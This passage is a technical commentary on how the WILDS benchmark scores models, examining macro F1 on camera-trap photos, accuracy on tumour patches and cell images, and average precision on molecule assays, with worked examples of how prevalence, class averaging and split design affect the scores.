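| ERM | 47.0 | 31.0 | 75.7 | 71.6 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| ERM, reweighted classes | 42.2 | 26.2 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

ERM's macro F1 is 16.0 points lower at new cameras than at familiar ones, but its accuracy is only 4.1 points lower. IRM's macro F1 drops by 7.3 points even though it loses almost no accuracy. Group DRO's macro F1 drops by 13.6 points even though its accuracy is slightly higher at the new cameras.

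The choice of metric also changes how the methods compare. At the new cameras, Group DRO's accuracy is 1.1 points above ERM's, which is well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 2.0 points for Group DRO and 2.5 for ERM). On accuracy alone, the two methods look equally good. But Group DRO's macro F1 is 7.1 points lower, so it probably does worse on the less common species.

Reweighting the classes lowered macro F1 by 4.8 points at the new cameras, even though it gives every species equal weight in training, as macro F1 does in evaluation. This may be because putting more weight on a handful of photos adds no new information about the species and encourages the model to memorise those photos. A model that predicts rare species too often also produces false positives, as Model B does.

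The contrast between a large drop in F1 and a small drop in accuracy looks less solid once the validation sets come in. These are ERM's scores on all four sets:

| Set | Macro F1 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 48.8 | 82.5 |
| OOD validation | 37.4 | 62.7 |
| ID test | 47.0 | 75.7 |
| OOD test | 31.0 | 71.6 |

From the ID to the OOD validation set, accuracy falls by 19.8 points and macro F1 by 11.4. Accuracy also differs by 6.8 points between the two ID sets, although both come from familiar cameras. This is more than the 4.1 points of accuracy that ERM loses between the ID and OOD test sets. Macro F1 differs by only 1.8 points between the ID sets and falls by more than 11 points in both comparisons with new cameras, so for this dataset it is more consistent evidence that performance drops at new cameras.

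ERM has a higher macro F1 but a lower accuracy on the OOD validation set than on the OOD test set. The same is true of the other four methods in the first table, which suggests that the cause lies in the photos. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy partly to empty photos, which make up a smaller share of the OOD validation set. For example, a model that gets 90% of empty photos and 54% of animal photos right has an accuracy of 72% if half the photos are empty and 63% if a quarter are.

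### Which classes enter the average

Macro F1 has a different explanation. Koh and colleagues average it only over the classes that occur in the set they are scoring, and those classes differ between sets. A rare species may appear at one of the 32 validation cameras and at none of the 48 test cameras, or the other way round.

Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.80 on each of 60 common species and 0.20 on each of 40 rare ones. Its macro F1 is 0.56 on a set with all 100 species, but 0.71 on a set with the 60 common species and only 10 of the rare ones. The OOD test set has almost three times as many photos as the OOD validation set and 16 more cameras, so it may well include more of the rare species, which would help to explain the lower score on the test set.

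Macro F1 scores from different sets are therefore not strictly comparable, and the official gap of 16.0 points is between two averages that may cover different species. Comparisons of methods on the same set avoid this problem, because every score averages over the same species. To compare scores between sets, one could average only over the species that occur in both.

Even that would not make the scores fully comparable, because F1 also depends on how common a species is. Model B finds every ocelot and mistakes one empty photo in nine for an ocelot. At the same rates, a set with 72 empty photos, 8 deer and 20 ocelots would give 20 true positives and 8 false positives. The F1 for ocelots would be 0.83, compared with 0.29 in the original set, which had 2 ocelots. F1 can therefore fall for a species that is common at the familiar cameras and scarce at the new ones, even if the model recognises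 it equally well at both.

Koh and colleagues also removed all test photos of classes that do not occur in the training set. The score therefore covers new cameras but no new species, although a camera in a new place may well photograph a species that is not in the training set.

The rule about classes also matters to anyone who calculates the metric independently. People often use `sklearn.metrics.f1_score`, from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, which by default averages over every class that occurs in either the true labels or the predictions. For example, a model might label two empty photos "ocelot" and make no other errors on a set of 92 empty photos, 8 photos of deer and none of ocelots. The WILDS rule leaves ocelots out of the average, so the macro F1 is 0.99. With scikit-learn's default, it is 0.66, because ocelots are included with an F1 of 0.

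Averaging over a fixed list of all 182 classes would cause a different problem. For a class with no photos and no predictions, F1 is zero divided by zero, which scikit-learn counts as 0 by default. If only 100 of the classes occurred in a set, even a perfect model would score 0.55.

Implementing the WILDS rule takes one extra argument in code. MillionTrees, a package for scoring tree detection whose metrics module is much like the one in WILDS, passes scikit-learn a list of the classes found in the true labels. A prediction of any other class then counts only as an error for the photo's true class.

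### Two formulas called macro F1

Researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different quantities. Koh and colleagues calculate F1 for each class and then average the results, and scikit-learn does the same under its "macro" option. The alternative is to average precision and recall over the classes first and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages:

$$\frac{2 \bar{P} \bar{R}}{\bar{P} + \bar{R}}, \qquad \bar{P} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c} P_c, \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c} R_c$$

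Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call the WILDS version "averaged F1" and the alternative "F1 of averages". *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a 2009 paper by Sokolova and Lapalme as an early mention of the F1 of averages, and lists several later papers that use it. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021), for example, defines macro F1 as the F1 of averages.

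For Model A, both formulas give 0.63 (counting its undefined precision as 0). For Model B, averaged F1 is 0.74 and the F1 of averages is 0.83. Model B has perfect recall but very poor precision for ocelots, so its F1 for that class is only 0.29. Averaged F1 includes that low score, while the F1 of averages first averages precision and recall separately across classes, so the other classes dilute the poor precision.

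Opitz and Burst proved that the F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. The difference can approach 0.5. In one of their examples, one class has 10,100 items and the other has 100. A model mislabels 10,000 items from the larger class and gets the rest right. Only 2% of its labels are correct, and its averaged F1 is 0.02, but its F1 of averages is 0.50.

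The two formulas can also rank models differently. In another example by Opitz and Burst, pushing a classifier's predictions towards one class raised the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend averaged F1, because people usually choose macro F1 to give rare and common classes equal weight, and they ask researchers to at least state which formula they use. On iWildCam, the simplest way to avoid a mismatch between formulas is to use the official evaluation code in the WILDS package.

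### Noisy labels and bursts of photos

A camera trap usually takes several photos in quick succession when something triggers it. Some ecologists give the whole burst one label, so an empty photo at the end may have the label of an animal that has already left. Others label each photo separately. Koh and colleagues point out that this limits the score any model can reach.

Wrong labels lower the F1 ceiling more for rare species. Suppose an ocelot appears in two photos and is gone by the third, but all three are labelled "ocelot". If these are the only ocelot photos in the set, a model that classifies all three correctly has a recall of two thirds and an F1 of 0.80 for ocelots. If the set also has 90 correctly labelled empty photos, the same wrong label lowers the F1 for "empty" only to 0.99.

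Koh and colleagues consider the noise equal at familiar and new cameras, which is reasonable on average because they assigned the cameras at random. But a model may benefit from wrong labels at a familiar camera. If it has learned to associate a background with ocelots, it may label the empty third photo "ocelot" and be scored as correct, which could not happen at a new camera with a different background. This would widen the gap, though probably not by much.

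Bursts also reduce the number of independent observations in the test set. Macro F1 counts every photo separately, although photos in a burst can be nearly identical. If ten test photos of a species show one animal on one visit, a model is likely to get most of them right or most of them wrong, so its F1 for that species depends on effectively one observation. Koh and colleagues kept each burst within one split, so a test photo has no near-copy from the same burst in the training set.

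A model can also score higher by using the whole burst, for instance by taking the median of its predictions across the photos. The top entries in the Kaggle competition used the bursts and cropped the photos with a separate animal detector, but the WILDS baselines do neither. Scoring each burst once would be closer to counting animal visits, which matter more to an ecologist than the number of photos per visit.

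### How much a single photo can count

If a species has only one photo in the test set, its F1 is 0 when the model misses it and 1 when the model finds it without any false positives. Macro F1 averages over at most 182 classes, so that one photo can change it by at least 0.55 points on a 0 to 100 scale, while changing accuracy by only 0.002 points. CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points of macro F1 at the new cameras, and four such species could account for that lead.

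The standard deviations that Koh and colleagues report do not include this uncertainty, because they measure only how much the score varies between training runs, all tested on the same 42,791 photos. At new cameras, macro F1 varies less between runs than accuracy does. ERM's standard deviation is 1.3 points for macro F1 and 2.5 for accuracy, and across CORAL's three runs it is 0.1 for macro F1 and 4.3 for accuracy. A different set of 48 cameras could still change CORAL's macro F1 by far more than 0.1 points.

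One could estimate the uncertainty from the test set by repeatedly drawing 48 cameras from it at random, with replacement, and calculating the score for each draw. One has to draw whole cameras because photos from the same burst or place are not independent. Each draw would also change which species are present, which would cause some of the variation in the score. Accuracy avoids that problem, but it can be very unstable at single cameras.

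### Why accuracy belongs beside macro F1

An accuracy of 71.6% means that about 12,150 of the 42,791 photos from new cameras have the wrong label, and someone who wants a clean dataset has to find and correct them. A macro F1 of 31.0 can't be converted into a number of photos. Macro F1 also gives "empty" at most the weight of one species, although recognising empty photos reliably would spare ecologists from looking at a third of the collection. For that purpose, the precision and recall of the "empty" class would be more informative than either overall score.

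Macro F1 is still the usual main metric for iWildCam. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses it because frequent classes, such as empty photos, influence it less than they influence accuracy. Reporting accuracy as well takes almost no extra work, since the evaluation function in the WILDS package returns all the metrics from the WILDS paper.

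Recent results show how much a reader can miss by looking at only one of the two metrics. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report both for eleven methods and variants, each trained five times. They used only 64 training cameras, so their scores can't be compared with the official ones, but they can be compared with each other because all the methods share the same setup. Their own method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each training camera. At a new camera, it gives the most weight to the classifiers from cameras with similar-looking photos. ARM-CML, an earlier method, adjusts a single model to the new camera using an average of features from that camera's photos.

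| Method | Average accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| ARM-CML | 54.1 | 14.7 |
| LADDER, equal weights | 44.4 | 4.5 |
| LADDER | 61.7 | 11.6 |

LADDER has the highest accuracy of the eleven methods, 7.6 points above ARM-CML, while ARM-CML has the highest macro F1, 3.1 points above LADDER. Both differences are several times the standard deviation between runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in training. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between overall accuracy and balanced performance across classes. The trade-off is even clearer in the variant of LADDER that gives all its classifiers equal weight. Its accuracy is about the same as ERM's, given that ERM's varies by 5.5 points between runs, but its macro F1 is less than half of ERM's.

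## Average accuracy and the tumour and cell images

WILDS uses average accuracy, the share of test examples that a model gets right, for the tumour images of Camelyon17 and the cell images of RxRx1. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it relies on conditions that the data may not meet. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy in a yes-or-no task weights both kinds of error equally and assumes that the test data resemble the data in actual use. The classes should also be balanced, or a model can score well by always naming the most common one. These conditions conflict in tumour detection, because tumours are rare in practice and a balanced test set would not reflect that.

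### Tumour patches

Camelyon17 has 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The original collection has 1,000 slides, but pathologists outlined the tumours on only these 50. Koh and colleagues cut them into overlapping patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A patch is labelled "tumour" if at least one pixel in its central square of 32 by 32 shows tumour, so a "normal" patch can still have tumour outside that square.

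| Split | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same 3 | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | 1 other | 10 | 34,904 |
| OOD test | 1 further | 10 | 85,054 |

The researchers kept nearly all the tumour patches and randomly sampled normal ones so that every hospital and split had equal numbers of each. This makes accuracy easy to interpret, because guessing and always answering "normal" both give 50%.

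Tumour patches usually make up a much smaller share of real slides. Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images*, used an earlier collection of the same kind. On slides with tumour, the median share of tumour patches was 2%, with a range of 0.01% to 70%. Many slides have no tumour, which lowers the overall share further.

### The same model at 50% and at 1% tumour

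Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, is the share of tumour patches that a model flags, and specificity is the share of normal patches that it leaves alone. If $\pi$ is the share of tumour among all patches (the prevalence), then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{specificity}$$

*Evidence Field for Histopathology* (Siddique, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) reports sensitivity and specificity for the Camelyon17 test hospital. ResNet-18, a standard image network, had a sensitivity of 44.5% and a specificity of 90.7%. The paper's own model, Evidence Field, had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 87.8%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 patches.

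| Model | Prevalence | Tumour patches found | Tumour patches missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Share of alarms that are tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50% | 22,250 | 27,750 | 4,650 | 67.6% | 82.7% |
| Evidence Field | 50% | 42,850 | 7,150 | 6,100 | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 445 | 555 | 9,207 | 90.2% | 4.6% |
| Evidence Field | 1% | 857 | 143 | 12,078 | 87.8% | 6.6% |

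At 50% prevalence, Evidence Field is 19 points more accurate than ResNet-18. At 1%, ResNet-18 is ahead by about 2.5 points, although it misses more than half of the tumour patches and Evidence Field misses one in seven. A model that never reports a tumour would beat both, with an accuracy of 99%. At this prevalence, most of the tumours either model reports are also false alarms.

On a balanced test set, accuracy is simply the mean of sensitivity and specificity. This mean is called balanced accuracy, and *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, offers it as a metric that does not depend on prevalence. It does imply a particular view of costs, however. Suppose that a missed tumour patch is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm. The average cost per patch is then

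$$c\,\pi\,(1 - \text{sensitivity}) + (1 - \pi)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Balanced accuracy gives both error rates equal weight, which matches this formula only if $c = (1 - \pi)/\pi$, or 99 at 1% prevalence. Camelyon17's metric therefore ranks models as if one missed tumour patch were as bad as 99 false alarms. The exact value of $c$ matters little in the example, because Evidence Field finds 412 more tumour patches with 2,871 more false alarms and is therefore the better model whenever a missed patch is at least seven times as bad as a false alarm. The choice of $c$ could decide the ranking of two models that are closer together.

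A user could also change the threshold at which a model reports a tumour. A model trained on balanced data predicts probabilities that are too high for a setting where tumour is rare. If only the prevalence differs, a predicted probability of 99% at 50% prevalence corresponds to 50% at 1% prevalence. Raising the threshold would remove many false alarms, but the model would miss more tumour. Accuracy at one threshold does not measure this trade-off.

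Pathologists also work with whole slides. The median slide in the data of Liu and colleagues has 90,000 patches, and at a specificity of 90.7%, a tumour-free slide of that size would produce about 8,400 false alarms. Liu and colleagues instead measured the share of tumours a model finds at a fixed number of false alarms per slide, merging nearby alarms into one. Their best models found 92.4% of the tumours at eight false alarms per slide. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that such slide-level measures are common in the field, and they chose balanced patches to make the data easier to work with.

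### One test hospital

The official score is an average over all test patches, so slides with large tumours have more influence on it because they supply more patches. All the test patches come from the hospital whose slides look the most unusual, probably mainly because of how it stains its tissue.

The number of patches makes the result look more precise than it is. If the 85,054 patches were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a sampling error of only about 0.16 points. But they come from nine patients, and patches from one patient resemble each other. Siddique and colleagues repeatedly drew whole patients at random to estimate the uncertainty in the probability that a model scores a random tumour patch higher than a random normal one. A model that guesses would get 0.5. For ResNet-18 the estimate was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.85, so nine patients are too few to rule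 out that the network is no better than guessing.

These are the average accuracies of the four WILDS baselines over ten training runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Split | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 93.2 (5.2) | 93.7 (5.2) | 91.6 (7.7) | 95.4 (3.6) |
| OOD validation | 84.9 (3.1) | 85.5 (2.2) | 86.2 (1.4) | 86.2 (1.4) |
| OOD test | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) |

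CORAL is ahead of ERM on both validation sets but has the lowest accuracy of all four methods on the test set. Its 1.3-point lead at the validation hospital could be chance. At the test hospital it trails ERM by 10.8 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference, so chance variation in training is an unlikely explanation. ERM's 1.9-point lead over Group DRO could easily be chance.

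Results from the validation hospital also overstate ERM's accuracy, which is 14.6 points lower at the test hospital. This is partly because Koh and colleagues stopped each training run at the point where accuracy at the validation hospital was highest, which raises the validation score and makes it vary less between runs.

The mixed-to-test comparison moved one of the ten test slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The added slide held about 6% of the test patches and made up less than 2% of the enlarged training set. The network can therefore learn to classify much of this hospital's tissue correctly, but had lacked examples of it. Moving more slides would probably have raised accuracy further, but would have left fewer for testing.

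### Underspecification

Training a neural network can be like solving $x + y = 10$, which has many solutions and no reason to prefer one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can still behave very differently on other data.

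Suppose that tumour tissue at the three training hospitals has both unusually large cell nuclei and a darker colour. One model might rely on the nuclei and another on the colour, with the same accuracy on images from those hospitals. If the test hospital stains all its tissue darker, only the model that relies on nuclei still works. Training does not favour either model, so the result can depend on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training images.

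D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the features that are best for the training distribution are wrong for the new setting. In a structural conflict, all training runs should fail in much the same way. Researchers can therefore look for underspecification by changing only the seed and comparing the results. On Camelyon17, a standard deviation of 6.4 points means that the accuracies of two ERM runs at the test hospital differ by about 7 points on average. This is why WILDS calls for ten runs on this dataset instead of three.

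That spread is suggestive, but ERM's accuracy on familiar hospitals (ID) also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Koh and colleagues note that in most of WILDS, OOD scores vary only slightly more than ID scores. Some of the ID variation on Camelyon17 probably comes from stopping each run when it does best on the validation hospital, which may not be when it does best on the training hospitals.

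*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives clearer evidence by comparing models with equal ID accuracy. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. The models differed in design as well as seed, and the range stayed wide after averaging ten runs of each model, so the seed alone does not explain it. Strong data augmentation narrowed the range but did not eliminate it.

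Another possible cause is the similarity between patches from the same slide. A model that misjudges one patch will probably misjudge hundreds like it, which makes its accuracy vary more. Miller and colleagues tested this on ordinary photos by filling a dataset with altered copies of a few originals. Having few distinct test images increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than having few distinct training images did.

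There may also be some inherent conflict between ID and OOD accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) trained models on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and found some with higher OOD accuracy but lower ID accuracy. Picking the model with the best ID accuracy would then give worse results at the new hospital. The loss of accuracy can be large. In an experiment in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026), the checkpoint (a saved state of the network) selected by ordinary validation was 53.1% accurate at the test hospital, while another candidate reached 73.2%.

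Accuracy at a validation hospital does not reliably predict accuracy at the test hospital either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) found that models differed in how they traded one against the other, and that neither followed ID accuracy. But accuracy on 1% of the test hospital's patches, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on all of them. A hospital could therefore choose well between models by labelling a few hundred of its own patches, as long as they came from enough different patients.

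The official 70.3% also depends on the training recipe, which trained a DenseNet-121 from scratch. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) followed much the same recipe and got similar results, with 96.6% on ID validation, 78.7% at the validation hospital and 67.3% at the test hospital. In *HypCBC* (2026), however, ERM reached 91.2% at the validation hospital and 94.0% at the test hospital, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points over five runs. ERM specifies only the loss, and a different network, starting point or augmentation can change the result by far more than the four baselines differ from one another. Which hospital is harder can also change, as the ResNet-18 of Siddique and colleagues was 58.9% accurate at the validation hospital and 67.6% at the test hospital.

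### Cell images and cell types

The images in RxRx1 show human cells treated with a small RNA molecule that suppresses a particular gene, and the model has to name the treatment. Each experiment is a separate batch and includes 1,108 treatments once each. Another 30 treatments and the untreated cells serve as controls and appear four times each. These 31 controls are under 3% of the classes but fill about 10% of the wells. The classes are otherwise balanced, and a random guess is right less than 0.1% of the time.

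Equal error costs are also a reasonable assumption here, because naming a known treatment is not the real goal. Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues (2023), in *RxRx1*, designed the task to test whether a method can recognise a treatment's effect despite batch effects, the unintended technical differences between experiments. The main difficulty with accuracy is the mix of cell types. Each experiment uses only one of four types:

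| Cell type | Training experiments | OOD validation experiments | OOD test experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUVEC (umbilical vein) | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| RPE (retina) | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| HepG2 (liver) | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| U2OS (bone tumour) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

(Koh and colleagues list three U2OS experiments for validation. That must be a misprint, because the validation set has four experiments in total and the other three cell types account for three of them. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) also describes the validation set as one batch per cell type.)

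ERM is 19.4% accurate on the validation set and 29.9% on the test set. Koh and colleagues again point to the mix of cell types, which this time differs a good deal between the two sets. HUVEC, the easiest type for the model, rises from a quarter of the validation experiments to half of the test experiments, while U2OS falls from a quarter to a fourteenth. For example, a model with an accuracy of 48.8% on HUVEC, 12% on RPE and HepG2, and 4.8% on U2OS would have these two overall scores. The mix can therefore account for the whole difference, but only if accuracy on HUVEC is far above the rest, between 46% and 57%. The validation set has only one experiment per cell type, so an unusually poor batch could also have lowered its score.

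The validation score effectively weights every cell type equally, whereas HUVEC dominates the official test score. If a new method raised accuracy on U2OS by 10 points, the validation score would rise by 2.5 points and the test score by only 0.7. The same improvement on HUVEC would raise the validation score by 2.5 points and the test score by 5.

Koh and colleagues considered scoring models on their worst cell type but decided against it because there is so little training data for U2OS cells that doing well on them might not be a realistic goal. The test set also has only one U2OS experiment, so a worst-type score could depend on the quirks of a single batch. These are good reasons not to make worst-type accuracy the official metric, but a laboratory that works with U2OS cells would still need to know the accuracy for that type.

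The scores are low partly because the WILDS group reduced the images. They kept three of the six colour channels and a quarter of the area of the public RxRx1 images. Sypetkowski and colleagues used the fuller images, a larger network and more augmentation, and their standard classifier was 75.1% accurate on new batches. WILDS also scores the two images of each well separately, although combining them would give the model more information about the same cells.

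Accuracy can even rise without the model getting better at recognising cells. Because each of the 1,108 treatments normally occurs once per experiment, a program can assign treatments to all the wells together. If two wells both look like treatment A, it gives A to the better match and the next most likely treatment to the other. Koh and colleagues ask researchers not to do this, since it exploits the layout of the experiments and does not help a model generalise to new batches.

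Despite its different mix of cell types, the RxRx1 validation set ranks the four baselines in the same order as the test set:

| Method | OOD validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 19.4 | 29.9 |
| CORAL | 18.5 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| IRM | 5.6 | 8.2 |

The standard deviations across runs are at most 0.4 points, except for IRM's 1.1 on the test set, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance. Validation scores on Camelyon17 are much closer to 100%, but they are a far worse guide to which method will do best on the test set.

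## Average precision and the molecule data

OGB-MolPCBA, the molecule dataset, has 437,929 small molecules and 128 laboratory tests (assays). Each assay tests for one kind of biological activity, such as binding to a particular enzyme, and a molecule that shows this activity is labelled "active" in that assay. Only about 1.4% of the labels are positive (active), and many labels are missing because nobody ran every assay on every molecule.

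WILDS adopted the dataset, its split and its metric from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of datasets for machine learning on graphs. If a model predicts assay results well, chemists can run the assays on only the most promising candidates. *Chemical space separation* (Reimer, Do and Green, 2026) cites estimates of between $10^{23}$ and $10^{60}$ possible drug-like molecules, so most candidates will be unlike anything in the training data.

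### Scaffolds and the scaffold split

A scaffold is the core of a molecule. *BenchMake* (2025) defines it as the ring system and the atoms that link the rings, without the side chains. Aspirin, paracetamol and ibuprofen all have the same scaffold, a single benzene ring.

Molecules with the same scaffold often have similar properties. As *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) explains, a random split can put some of these relatives in the training set and others in the test set, so that a model is tested on molecules much like those it trained on. A scaffold split prevents this by keeping all molecules with the same scaffold together. OGB-MolPCBA sorts the scaffolds by size:

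| Split | Scaffolds | Molecules per scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The 44,930 largest | 7.8 on average |
| OOD validation | The next 31,361 | 1.4 on average |
| OOD test | The 43,793 smallest | 1 |

Koh and colleagues use this order because large scaffolds in the training set give methods several molecules per domain to learn from, and small ones make the test set as varied as possible. The order also makes the OGB-MolPCBA test set unrepresentative, since a common core such as benzene never appears in it. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which uses the same convention on other data, notes that it leaves the rarest chemistry for testing.

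### How average precision works

A model that calls every molecule inactive in every assay gets about 98.6% of the labels right and finds nothing. Average precision (AP) instead measures how close the actives are to the top of a ranked list. For one assay, it sorts the labelled molecules by the model's predicted probability of activity and ignores the unlabelled ones. At the rank of each active, it takes the precision so far, which is the share of actives among the molecules down to that rank. AP is the mean of these values. With $P$ actives, and $r_i$ as the rank of the $i$-th active from the top,

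$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{i}{r_i}$$

Suppose an assay has ten labelled molecules, and a model ranks the two active ones first and fourth. The precision is 1/1 at the first active and 2/4 at the second, so AP is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Ranking the actives first and second would give a perfect AP of 1.

Average precision (AP) depends only on the order in which a model ranks the molecules. Halving all of a model's predicted probabilities wouldn't change its AP, so AP can't show whether the probabilities are accurate or where to put a threshold.

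### Why the share of actives matters

If each inactive molecule in the example is replaced with two that get the same prediction, without otherwise changing the order, the second active moves from rank 4 to rank 6 and AP falls to (1/1 + 2/6)/2 = 0.67. The model distinguishes actives from inactives as well as before, but more inactives now rank above the second active. AP therefore depends on prevalence, as F1 does, and AP scores from two sets are safe to compare only if the sets have the same positive rate.

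Because so few molecules are active, even a small difference in prevalence matters. If a model's precision at some threshold is 34.4% when 1.4% of the molecules are active, it would be 27.2% at the same threshold if only 1.0% were active. These figures match ERM's AP scores on the random split and the scaffold split, so a change of 0.4 percentage points in the positive rate could produce a drop of that size even if the model distinguished active from inactive molecules equally well.

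Koh and colleagues plotted the share of positive labels and the share of missing labels for all 128 assays, and found both very similar across the training, validation and test sets. A large difference in prevalence therefore does not explain the drop. Small differences could still contribute, and reporting the positive rates next to the scores would be useful.

### Average precision or ROC area

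The main alternative to AP is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen active molecule ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. In the ten-molecule example, the first active ranks above all eight inactives and the second above six of them, so the ROC area is (8 + 6)/16 = 0.875. Duplicating every inactive leaves this area unchanged.

Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, for which AP is the usual estimate, whenever positives are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, calls it more informative than ROC area on highly imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this as a general rule. They proved that the two areas differ in how they weight false positives. Let $F$ be the share of inactives ranked above a given active, $s$ the share of all molecules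 ranked at least as high as that active, and $\pi$ the prevalence. Averaging over the actives gives

$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[F], \qquad \text{precision-recall area} = 1 - (1 - \pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F}{s}\right]$$

In the example, $F$ is 0 for the first active and 2/8 for the second, and $s$ is 4/10 for the second. The formulas give 0.875 and 0.75, as before. Because of the division by $s$, an inactive near the top of the list lowers average precision more than one further down.

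AP rewards a correction near the top of the ranking more than one lower down, while ROC area rewards both equally. If the only two actives rank second and ninth out of ten molecules, moving the higher-ranked one up one place raises AP by 0.25, but moving the lower-ranked one up one place raises it by only 0.014. Either change raises ROC area by 0.0625.

The better metric therefore depends on the use. McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC area when the use is unknown or when missing a positive is very harmful, as in cancer screening. They recommend precision-recall area when false positives are a serious problem and only the top of the list matters, and give the example of choosing candidate molecules for expensive experiments. This makes AP a sensible choice for OGB-MolPCBA, although *Open Graph Benchmark* and the WILDS paper both justify it by the skewed classes instead.

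Many people believe that class imbalance alone is enough reason to prefer precision-recall area to ROC area. McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim, 167 of them without a citation. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects ROC area because a low false positive rate can still mean many false positives, as with the tumour patches at 1% prevalence. This concern is real, but it is about what users need to know. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that precision-recall area is usually lower than ROC area under imbalance because it measures something different, so the gap does not mean that ROC area is an overestimate.

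AP can also favour groups with more positives when positive rates differ across the data. McDermott and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the correction that most increases the area under the precision-recall curve is in the group with more positives. In simulations with positive rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by this metric favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. The effect on real datasets was mild, but it grew with the difference in positive rates. In a molecule assay, the groups could be chemical families, so AP may rise more for improvements on families rich in actives than for improvements on those where actives are rare.

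### What the mean over assays hides

The official score is a plain mean over the assays, so an assay with five actives counts as much as one with five hundred. If an assay had only one labelled active in the test set, ranking that molecule second instead of first would lower the assay's AP from 1 to 0.5. This would lower the mean over 128 assays by 0.39 points on a scale of 0 to 100, more than the standard deviation of 0.3 points between ERM's training runs.

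The AP of a random ranking also differs between assays, because it is close to the assay's positive rate. An AP of 5% is no better than guessing if 5% of the molecules are active, but about fifty times better if 0.1% are. Both results contribute equally to the mean AP.

A mean average precision (AP) of 27.2 does not show whether the model is mediocre on every assay or good on some and useless on others. A chemist interested in one enzyme needs the AP, the number of active molecules and the positive rate in the assay for that enzyme.

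### Domains with one molecule

Researchers can calculate a score for each test domain in most WILDS datasets, but not in OGB-MolPCBA, where each test domain is a single molecule. For one molecule, average precision is 1 if the molecule is active, whatever the model predicts, and undefined if it is inactive. Researchers therefore can't calculate a meaningful domain average or worst-domain score, or use the official score to identify which scaffolds the model fails on.

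One could group similar scaffolds into larger families and calculate AP for each. But at the average positive rate, a family of 500 molecules would have only about seven actives per assay, and missing labels would reduce that number further.

The training domains are also small. With 7.8 molecules per scaffold and 1.4% positives, a scaffold has on average about 0.1 active molecules for any one assay, so most scaffolds have none. Koh and colleagues cite the small domains as one reason why methods such as CORAL and IRM do badly on this dataset.

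### The random-split comparison

On a random split with the same proportions of training, validation and test data, ERM's AP is 34.4 instead of 27.2, a gap of 7.2 points, or about a fifth of the higher score. *Open Graph Benchmark* earlier reported nearly the same gap, 7.4 points, and also found drops on related datasets. On a dataset about activity against HIV, for example, ROC area was 5.7 points lower with a scaffold split.

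WILDS uses a random split for the molecule data because a mixed-to-test comparison would have to divide each test domain between training and testing, and a domain with only one molecule can't be divided.

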